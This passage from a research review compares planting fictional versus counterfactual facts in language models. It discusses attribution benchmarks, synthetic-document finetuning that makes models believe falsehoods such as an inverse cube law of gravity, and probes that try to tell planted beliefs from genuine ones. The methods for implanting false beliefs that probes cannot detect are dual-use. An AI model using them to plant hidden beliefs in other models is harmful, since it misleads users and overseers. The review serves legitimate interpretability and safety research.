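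Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, made the facts false instead. They argue that earlier tests favored BM25 because the queries and their proponents share so many words. They chose 20 answers, such as Microsoft, from the factual questions published with ROME. In half of the training examples that had a given answer, they replaced it with the same related one each time, such as Google, and they kept the true answer in the other half. The training set had 5,473 examples, including 3,000 unrelated ones.

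On these facts, BM25 fell behind the methods that use the model. Jiao and colleagues also ran the methods without replacement, on 285 real facts from FTRACE. The results for Llama 3.2 1B were:

| Method | Recall at 50, replaced answers | Recall at 50, FTRACE |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.236 | 0.858 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.552 | 0.450 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.584 | 0.129 |

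The order reverses completely, but the two columns come from different datasets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of making a fact false. A real fact in the FTRACE column has ten supporting examples. Each replacement averages about 62, so even a perfect method could find only about 80 per cent of them in its top 50.

The queries differ even more. In the FTRACE test, the proponents state the queried fact. In the counterfactual test, the query is about a subject that the researchers held out of training. For example, a training example says that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, was created in Canada, and the query is where Pietro Ferrero died. If the model answers Canada instead of Italy, the examples that replaced Italy with Canada count as the proponents. None of them needs to mention Ferrero, so BM25 loses its most useful match, the subject's name. The missing name probably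 explains more of BM25's decline than the false answers do.

The test therefore traces a habit of substitution rather than a single planted fact. All the proponents of a query also share its answer, so a baseline that picks any document with that answer might do well. Akyürek and colleagues included that baseline, but Jiao and colleagues do not report it.

An appendix checks whether the models adopted the false answers. The table shows their answers to the held-out questions, with and without training on the 20 sets of examples.

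| Model | False answer: without, with | True answer: without, with |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2.3%, 9.1% | 24.2%, 29.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.8%, 13.6% | 51.2%, 57.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9%, 43.6% | 85.5%, 37.2% |

The models picked up the replacements, but the two small ones still gave the true answer far more often. Jiao and colleagues traced only the questions on which a model gave the false answer in all five attempts. The size of the training set implies about 275 held-out questions, so the figures for Llama 3.2 1B would be based on fewer than 40 of them.

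Retraining provides better evidence that the gradient method found documents that influenced the models' answers. The researchers removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each replaced answer and trained the models again. Llama 3.2 1B then gave the false answer to 22.2 per cent of the traced questions when they had used BM25 to rank the examples, and to 10.2 per cent when they had used gradient similarity. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 27.3 and 1.0 per cent.

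The same check on the real facts weakens the case that counterfactual facts are the only fair test. LESS, another gradient method, had a recall of 0.165 on FTRACE with Llama 3.2 1B. Yet the model got only 30.4 per cent of the answers right after the examples LESS chose were removed, compared with 35.7 per cent after BM25's choices were removed. So a method can rank the labelled proponents poorly and still find examples that affect the answer.

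### Fabricated articles and their contradictions

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) planted longer documents. Their test set, FakeWiki, has 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented subjects. Three language models wrote the articles, and a language model then discarded titles that seemed to refer to something real. This is a weaker screen than the database searches described earlier. The researchers planted the articles in nine models by continued pretraining, with three passes through the data. They kept the test questions out of the training text, then asked each model the questions and tried to trace its responses.

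Each article has several variants. Some are paraphrases, and others put the same answers in an article on an unrelated topic, for example in a footnote. Both count as correct sources. The set also includes what Li and colleagues call anti-documents, which keep the subject's name and most of the wording but delete or change the details needed to answer the questions. A method that detects support for the answer should rank an anti-document below the original article, while one that only matches the topic will rank it as highly as the original.

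The researchers also used anti-documents as negative examples when training a ranking model to match responses with their sources. With plainly worded questions, the ranking model placed a correct source in its top ten 77.2 per cent of the time, averaged over the nine target models, compared with 55.7 per cent for the best text-matching baseline. With indirectly worded questions, the figures were only 17.7 and 12.0 per cent. The comparison included neither BM25 nor any gradient method based on training loss, so it provides no evidence about saturation.

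The training text included the variants, and apparently the anti-documents too. If so, a model could be trained on an article that gives one year for an invented event and on its anti-document, which gives another. A response with the altered year would come from the anti-document, but the scoring would treat that document as a wrong source. Experimenters who plant such contradictions should trace each answer to the documents that state it, or leave the anti-documents out of training and use them only as test candidates.

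### Natural documents that oppose a planted fact

The experimenter knows more of the relevant evidence for a fictional fact than for a counterfactual one. If the invented name is really new, a fictional fact has only planted proponents. A counterfactual fact also has natural documents that oppose it by stating the true answer, and its final probability reflects both the planted and the natural documents. This is an argument from how training works, since none of these studies measured the effect of the natural documents.

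The log-odds margin between the planted and the original answer makes the argument concrete:

final margin = margin before planting + change due to the planted documents.

For Gazi University, the margin between Glasgow and Ankara before planting is ln(0.001/0.80) ≈ −6.7, largely because natural documents place it in Ankara. For Durkavi University, the margin is ln(0.0012/0.22) ≈ −5.2, because its name sounds Turkish. If the planted documents raise both margins by 7.5, Glasgow becomes about twice as probable as Ankara for Gazi University and about ten times as probable for Durkavi University, even though the documents had the same effect on both margins.

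For Gazi University, an experimenter still has a complete list of the documents that taught the false answer. That list isn't enough to explain why the false answer ends up only twice as probable as Ankara, because natural documents about the university also matter and nobody can list them all. A low tracing score could then mean either that the method failed or that it correctly detected evidence for Ankara.

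Gradient methods should give negative scores to documents that oppose the planted fact. If the query's answer is Glasgow and a document's answer is Ankara, their gradients on the answer logits point in roughly opposite directions. When Glasgow has a probability of 0.5 and Ankara 0.4, a supporting document scores 0.41 and an opposing one −0.49. When Glasgow reaches 0.99 and Ankara falls to 0.01, the supporting document scores only 0.0002 and the opposing one −0.02. By the end of training, an opposing document's score can therefore be about a hundred times as large in absolute value as a supporting one's. Ranking documents by absolute score would put the opposing ones first.

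Word matching does not distinguish documents that support a fact from those that contradict it. BM25 would rank a natural article about Gazi University highly because the query contains the university's name, even though the article places it in Ankara. No natural text mentions the fictional Durkavi University. If the candidates include pretraining text, a counterfactual test should therefore be harder for BM25 than a fictional test with the same planted documents. DATE-LM could not show this because its candidates came only from the fine-tuning data.

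An experimenter can measure how contradicting documents affect a fact-tracing test by planting both sides of an invented fact. One copy of the model would train on 30 documents that place Durkavi University in Glasgow. Other copies would train on those 30 plus 10 or 30 documents that place it in Ankara. Because the experimenter would know every document for and against the fact, they could check whether a tracing method still finds the Glasgow documents as the number of Ankara documents grows, and whether it gives the Ankara documents negative scores.

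## Which kind better resembles naturally acquired knowledge

Each kind resembles natural knowledge only in part. Learning a fictional fact is like learning most natural facts in that the model doesn't have to give up another answer. A counterfactual fact is about a real subject with real connections to other things, and if the false claim is plausible, a model can treat it much like the truth. In the available experiments, plausible new facts about known entities came closest to natural ones, but experimenters can be less sure where the model learned them.

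### Five tests of resemblance

Experimenters can compare planted facts with natural ones by running the same five tests on both. The last column of the table shows which kind of planted fact is closer to natural ones, based on present evidence.

| Test | Natural facts | Closer planted kind |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prior | Usually no firmly held rival answer | Fictional |
| New wording and inference | The model can use them in reworded questions and in reasoning | Either, if the documents are varied |
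| Challenge | The model usually keeps its answer when someone disputes it | Plausible counterfactual; fictional facts lack a comparable test |
| Internal representation | Activations resemble those for other true statements | Plausible counterfactual |
| Further training | Most survive | Unknown |

The last row is effectively blank because the retention experiments did not compare natural facts with matched sets of fictional and counterfactual facts learned from documents. They mainly compared natural facts with edited ones, which faded faster.

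A planted fact doesn't need a perfect score on any of these tests to resemble natural knowledge. Dies and colleagues cite several studies in which models changed their factual judgments when a user disagreed, so a planted fact that the model kept despite every argument would be unnatural. To learn what score is normal, experimenters need to run the same tests on natural facts that the model is about as confident in as the planted ones.

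### The case for each kind

Before a model is first trained on text that dates a village church to 1840, it may assign more probability to some centuries than others, but no single date dominates. The model can therefore learn the date without replacing an earlier answer. The same is true when it learns a fictional fact, such as one about the invented Durkavi University.

However, the model has probably also trained on text about the village, the county and similar churches, and later documents may mention the church again, whereas the invented Durkavi University appears only in its planted documents. Inventing a subject also doesn't guarantee that competing answers will be weak, since Zucchet and colleagues' model gave confident wrong answers about people absent from its training data.

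A counterfactual fact is about a subject the model already connects to other things. The model associates Gazi University with a city, a country and other Turkish institutions, as it would when learning a natural fact about the university. Ordinary training also requires models to replace old answers. After a country elects a new president, newer documents name a different person than older ones, and a model that learns from both has to favor the newer name.

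Few counterfactual facts in the literature concern things that change over time, as a country's president does. One planted sentence says that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, when it is French. A person's mother tongue doesn't change, so if the sentence were true, all the earlier text giving hers as French would be wrong. Ordinary documents rarely overturn a permanent fact in this way.

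### Dated changes and flat contradictions

A dated change, like the Eiffel Tower's move to Rome in the earlier example, leaves the original answer true for the period before the change, while a flat contradiction makes it false for every period. An experimenter can check which of the two a model has learned by asking about the past. For example, a model asked where Gazi University was headquartered in 2010 should answer Ankara if the planted documents report a move to Glasgow in March 2026, but Glasgow if they say the university was always headquartered there.

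The evidence is mixed on whether models accept dated changes more easily than other changes. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two benchmarks that had reached opposite conclusions. Both measured the effect of putting a new answer in the prompt, and neither involved training. In DynamicQA, the new answer overrode the model's existing answer less often for facts that change over time than for permanent facts, while in MULAN it did so more often.

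Dey and colleagues applied DynamicQA's measure to both sets of facts. The score is higher when a conflicting passage shifts the model's distribution of answers more.

| Model | DynamicQA: permanent, changeable | MULAN: permanent, changeable |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 6.86, 6.61 | 5.95, 7.12 |
| Mistral Instruct | 5.84, 5.66 | 4.31, 5.94 |
| Qwen2 Instruct | 3.94, 3.38 | 4.39, 4.90 |

The disagreement persists even with the same measure, so much of it must come from the datasets. DynamicQA counts a fact as changeable if Wikipedia editors often revised it, which puts some permanent facts, such as who directed a film, in the wrong group. MULAN sorts facts by whether their relation can change, which is closer to the distinction that matters here.

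MULAN's result and the lower self-refutation rate that Li and colleagues found for real changes both suggest that models accept dated changes more easily, but neither establishes it. In MULAN, Llama 2 correctly answered 39 per cent of the changeable facts and 56 per cent of the permanent ones without any passage in the prompt, and a weakly held answer should be easier to shift whether or not the fact can change. In Li and colleagues' study, the models had probably seen many of the real changes in training.

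### How Slocum and colleagues planted false facts

The most thorough comparison of planted and genuine knowledge is *Believe It or Not*, in which Slocum and colleagues try to measure how deeply a model believes a planted fact. They call a belief deep if the fact generalises to related tasks, withstands scrutiny and is represented inside the model in a similar way to genuine knowledge.

Each of their 24 facts began as a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. One planted fact was that share traders unconsciously favor prices in Fibonacci ratios. Its context credits the discovery to an invented Dr Elena Marconi and describes an analysis of 14 million trades. A language model then listed types of document that might exist in such a world, such as textbooks and news articles. It proposed specific documents of each type, wrote them and revised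 them. Each fact had 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or roughly 20 million tokens per fact.

The researchers started every document with the same short tag but did not train the model to predict it. Without the tag and the added web text, the model brought up the planted subject in unrelated conversations. With both, it did so much less often, though still somewhat more than the original model.

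They also varied the documents to see what made planting work. Consistency with the universe context and direct statements of the fact helped most, and realism mattered much less. Replacing the people and institutions with famous real ones or invented ones made no clear difference. A notice at the top of each document calling it synthetic and false reduced belief only in the least plausible facts.

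Slocum and colleagues sorted the facts by judgment into nine egregious falsehoods, five subtle technical falsehoods, five false versions of events before the model's training data ends and five events after it. The original model's ratings of plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, were a poor predictor of how well planting would work. The probability that the model assigned to the false option in two-way multiple-choice questions was a better predictor, and explained about 60 per cent of the variation between facts on most tests. Part of this relationship may be trivial, because a claim that already has a fairly high probability needs little planting to score highly afterwards.

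### Using and defending a planted fact

The researchers tested generality with three kinds of task. For the false fact that bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, without asking for the temperature directly. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one, and the scores exclude unclear answers.

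The trained models usually reasoned from the planted fact in all three kinds of task, although they applied egregious facts less consistently in practical work. A model trained on the inverse cube law of gravity changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. On direct questions, belief was as strong in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, although the documents were all in English.

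To test robustness, the researchers told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find errors in a text that stated the planted fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Most of the more plausible facts survived all three tests. The egregious ones were fragile, though not equally so in every task. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Genuine knowledge of a basic law should not depend on the form of the question.

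Reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens had no consistent effect on Qwen3-32B's belief in six planted false facts, and the model changed its position partway through in no more than about 10 per cent of cases. This may mean the belief is firm, but Slocum and colleagues also suggest that training hasn't taught models to question what they believe. If that is the reason, errors learned naturally would persist just as well.

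*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that whether a belief holds across contexts probably depends more on its content than on its origin. The results for gravity and for the milder claims fit that view, since the researchers planted all these claims by the same method. Judging all counterfactual facts together would therefore be misleading, because a false claim about Dustin Johnson's golf career can pass for natural knowledge in tests that the inverse cube law fails.

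### What the activations show

Slocum and colleagues first trained an ordinary truth probe, like the one described earlier, on 200 true and false statements unrelated to the planted facts. They counted a success only if the probe classified the planted answer as true and the real answer as false. Models trained on documents passed this test for most facts outside the egregious grade. But a model given only a persuasive prompt also passed, and prompted models often gave up the claim under pressure. An ordinary probe is therefore a weak test of whether a planted fact resembles a natural one.

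In a stricter test, they checked whether any linear feature could separate planted falsehoods from the truth. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they had not planted. They then trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every topic. They included the planted true facts so that the probe could not succeed just by recognising synthetic documents.

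The probe detected most of the false facts, but it missed all those about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier events. By this measure, the most plausible false facts were indistinguishable from genuine knowledge. When the researchers left the planted true facts out of the probe's training, it detected more of the false facts about earlier events but still missed all those about later ones.

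A fact can fail this test even if the model does not represent it as false. The researchers found that the probe used features for false statements and conspiracy theories, but also features for hypothetical scenarios and for things being normal or expected. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text does, so the probe may have partly detected their style.

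Sutradhar and Roger studied Qwen3-8B with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they make more likely. They counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". When a model trained on documents about one false fact used that fact, the lens showed about as few of these words as it did for true facts, but they still appeared for other false facts. This suggests that document training can change how a model represents a fact, rather than only teaching it to repeat a claim it still treats as false. However, counting a particular set of words could miss the kinds of difference that the stricter probe found.

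Planting can also leave traces in a model regardless of whether the fact is fictional or counterfactual. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after training on a narrow subject, including 20 that had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The average difference between their activations on the first few words of unrelated web text indicated the subject of the training. After training on the cake documents, it pointed to words such as "culinary". An AI agent with access to these differences was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than one that could only talk to the models.

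Naturally acquired facts leave no such trace, because a model learns them among millions of others. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data removed most of the trace, though the model sometimes learned the intended material less well. Experimenters who study internal representations should include this text for both fictional and counterfactual facts, or they may study the effects of the training method instead.

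### Well-known fiction and unfamiliar names

None of Slocum and colleagues' facts has a wholly invented subject, although some contain invented details, such as a third main island of New Zealand. Better evidence about invented subjects comes from research that planted nothing. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, compared four kinds of statement in 16 open models:

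| Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| True | The city of Surat is located in India |
| False | The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic |
| Well-known fiction | The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean |
| Unfamiliar | The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates |

The researchers trained a linear probe to separate the true statements from the rest. They then relabelled either the fictional or the unfamiliar statements as true, retrained the probe and counted how many of its classifications changed. The language models stayed the same, so the count shows how closely the models' representations of the relabelled statements are entangled with their representations of real facts.

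Relabelling the unfamiliar statements flipped up to 40 per cent of judgments, with the largest effect on word definitions, while relabelling well-known fiction flipped at most 8.2 per cent. The models apparently separate well-known fictional places such as Bikini Bottom clearly from real ones, but do not consistently place unfamiliar names such as Norminsk.

In a revised version with 21 models and more closely matched names, the effect on the probe was much smaller. Fewer than 8 per cent of true statements stopped being classified as true in any subject area, and the order of the conditions was less consistent. The difference was clearer in the models' own answers. When the researchers had the models treat unfamiliar statements about cities as true, the models stopped accepting a median of 51 to 53 per cent of the true statements they had previously accepted. With well-known fiction, the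 figure was 17 to 27 per cent.

This partly favours fictional facts. A model seems to be unsure whether an invented city exists, as it might be with a real city it had never read about, rather than treating it as fiction. Results from the probes that Nutter and colleagues applied to Qwen3-14B are consistent with this. Before any facts were planted, the probes gave real entities an average probability of 76 per cent of being real and made-up ones 45 per cent.

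Accepting unfamiliar statements can disturb a model's judgments about real things. After training on documents about invented companies and products, the same model's average confidence that the planted entities were real rose from 25 to 95 per cent, but on the probes the figure for unrelated real entities fell from 76 to 60 per cent. This is a different form of the reality drift described earlier, in which made-up entities gained credibility under direct questioning.

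Statements like the one about Norminsk are also an extreme case, because both names are invented. A statement that ties an invented subject to a real city, such as "Durkavi University is in Glasgow", may be less disruptive, but Dies and colleagues did not test statements of this kind.

The measure of belief stability in their 2026 study, mentioned earlier, shows how well a belief fits with a model's others. Dies and colleagues give the example of a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The belief about Oslo is then more fragile. They define the stability of a belief P as

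γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x),

where x runs over all the other statements the model does not reject, including unfamiliar ones, and t is the lowest support that any of its beliefs has. If P stays above the threshold alongside 176 of 200 such statements, its stability is 0.88.

That was the typical value for city locations, compared with 0.71 for medical uses of drugs and 0.74 for word definitions. On its own, the strength of a model's support for a statement explained less than half of the variation in stability.

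The study included true, false and unfamiliar statements but no well-known fiction and no planted facts. If the measure were applied to planted facts, the location of the invented Durkavi University might look stable only because few statements bear on it. Gazi University's planted location would be tested against many statements that favor Ankara. To compare the two fairly, an experimenter would have to plant related facts about Durkavi University and condition on those.

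### Recalling the words without knowing the fact

A model can answer correctly about either kind of planted fact without having learned it the way it learns most natural facts. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, distinguish learning that two names appear together from learning how they are related. They invented 20 countries with capital cities and an animal that each city is famous for. One set of documents stated each fact plainly in ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton". The other set referred to the answer only indirectly. For example, a passage might give several cities different colors and then say that the capital of Andoria is colored green.

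They used two ratios to tell the kinds of learning apart. The comparison ratio divides the probability of the right city by that of another city after the same prompt. The negation ratio is

p(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is not").

A model that has learned the relation should score well above 1 on both ratios. After training on the plain statements, the models had a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio close to 1, meaning they were about as likely to output "Copperton" when the sentence denied it as when the sentence affirmed it. After training on the indirect passages, the models scored high on both ratios.

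Llama 3 8B answered every direct question correctly after either kind of training, but its other scores differed widely:

| Question | Plain statements | Indirect passages |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reverse question | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Comparison of two cities' animals | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two-step question | 38.8% | 92.5% |

The indirect passages list several candidates and single one out, as a multiple-choice question does, so practice with the format may explain part of that gain. It is less likely to explain the results on the two-step questions. The two kinds of learning also changed different parts of the network. When Zhang and colleagues undid the weight changes layer by layer, they found that direct answers learned from plain statements depended mainly on the middle layers, while multiple-choice performance always depended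 on the lowest third.

All of these facts were fictional, so applying the result to counterfactual facts is an inference, though a reasonable one, because the explanation doesn't depend on the subject being invented. A model trained on bare sentences about Gazi University may just learn to output "Glasgow" after the name. Slocum and colleagues found something similar with false facts about real things. Training on paraphrases of the universe context worked about as well as training on diverse documents for direct questions, but much less well for tasks that required the model to apply the fact.

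Natural knowledge can also be distorted by word associations. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models named Toronto as the capital of Canada because the two names so often appear together. Still, a well-known natural fact usually appears in many different contexts in the training data, including some where it is assumed rather than stated. Planted facts should appear in similarly varied contexts, and a negation prompt is an easy way to check whether the planting has worked.

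### The middle course

A plausible new fact about a known entity avoids the main objection to each kind. For example, the claim that Gazi University's chess club played its first away match in Glasgow has a real subject that the model can connect with other things, and it doesn't contradict an original answer. Much of what a model learns late in pretraining is probably also new detail about things that appeared earlier in its training data.

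The best evidence for this approach is that Slocum and colleagues' stricter probe detected none of their false facts about events after the training data ends. These facts also held up well when the researchers challenged them. But the original model already favored many of the false versions, so planting had less room to have an effect. On open questions about these events, the trained model declined to answer about 20 per cent of the time and the original model about 50 per cent, because the event was too recent. A model would seldom refuse to state a naturally acquired fact for that reason. The scores exclude these refusals.

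It is also hard to tell exactly which claims they planted. Their list of the five later events includes the June 2025 attack on Minnesota lawmakers, which really happened, but they say the events did not occur in the planted versions.

Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to accept any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. When given false facts about events before its training data ended, the model often reasoned from them as if from its own knowledge, nearly as often as a model trained on those facts. When given facts about later events, it more often named the prompt as the source. A claim in a prompt is not a planted fact, and models trained on documents about the later events did better. But the result shows that a lack of conflict with what a model already knows doesn't by itself make the model treat new information as its own.

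With this approach, experimenters can be less certain where the model's knowledge came from. No document about Durkavi University exists outside the experiment, but a model may be able to guess a plausible claim about a real university or infer it from what it already knows. If the claim concerns a real recent event, later training text may also support or contradict it. Experimenters can limit these problems by planting an arbitrary detail, such as the score of the chess match, and checking that a copy of the model not trained on the documents gives it a low probability. The harder the detail is to guess, the clearer its source, but if nothing else depends on the detail, there is little for a test of inference to measure.
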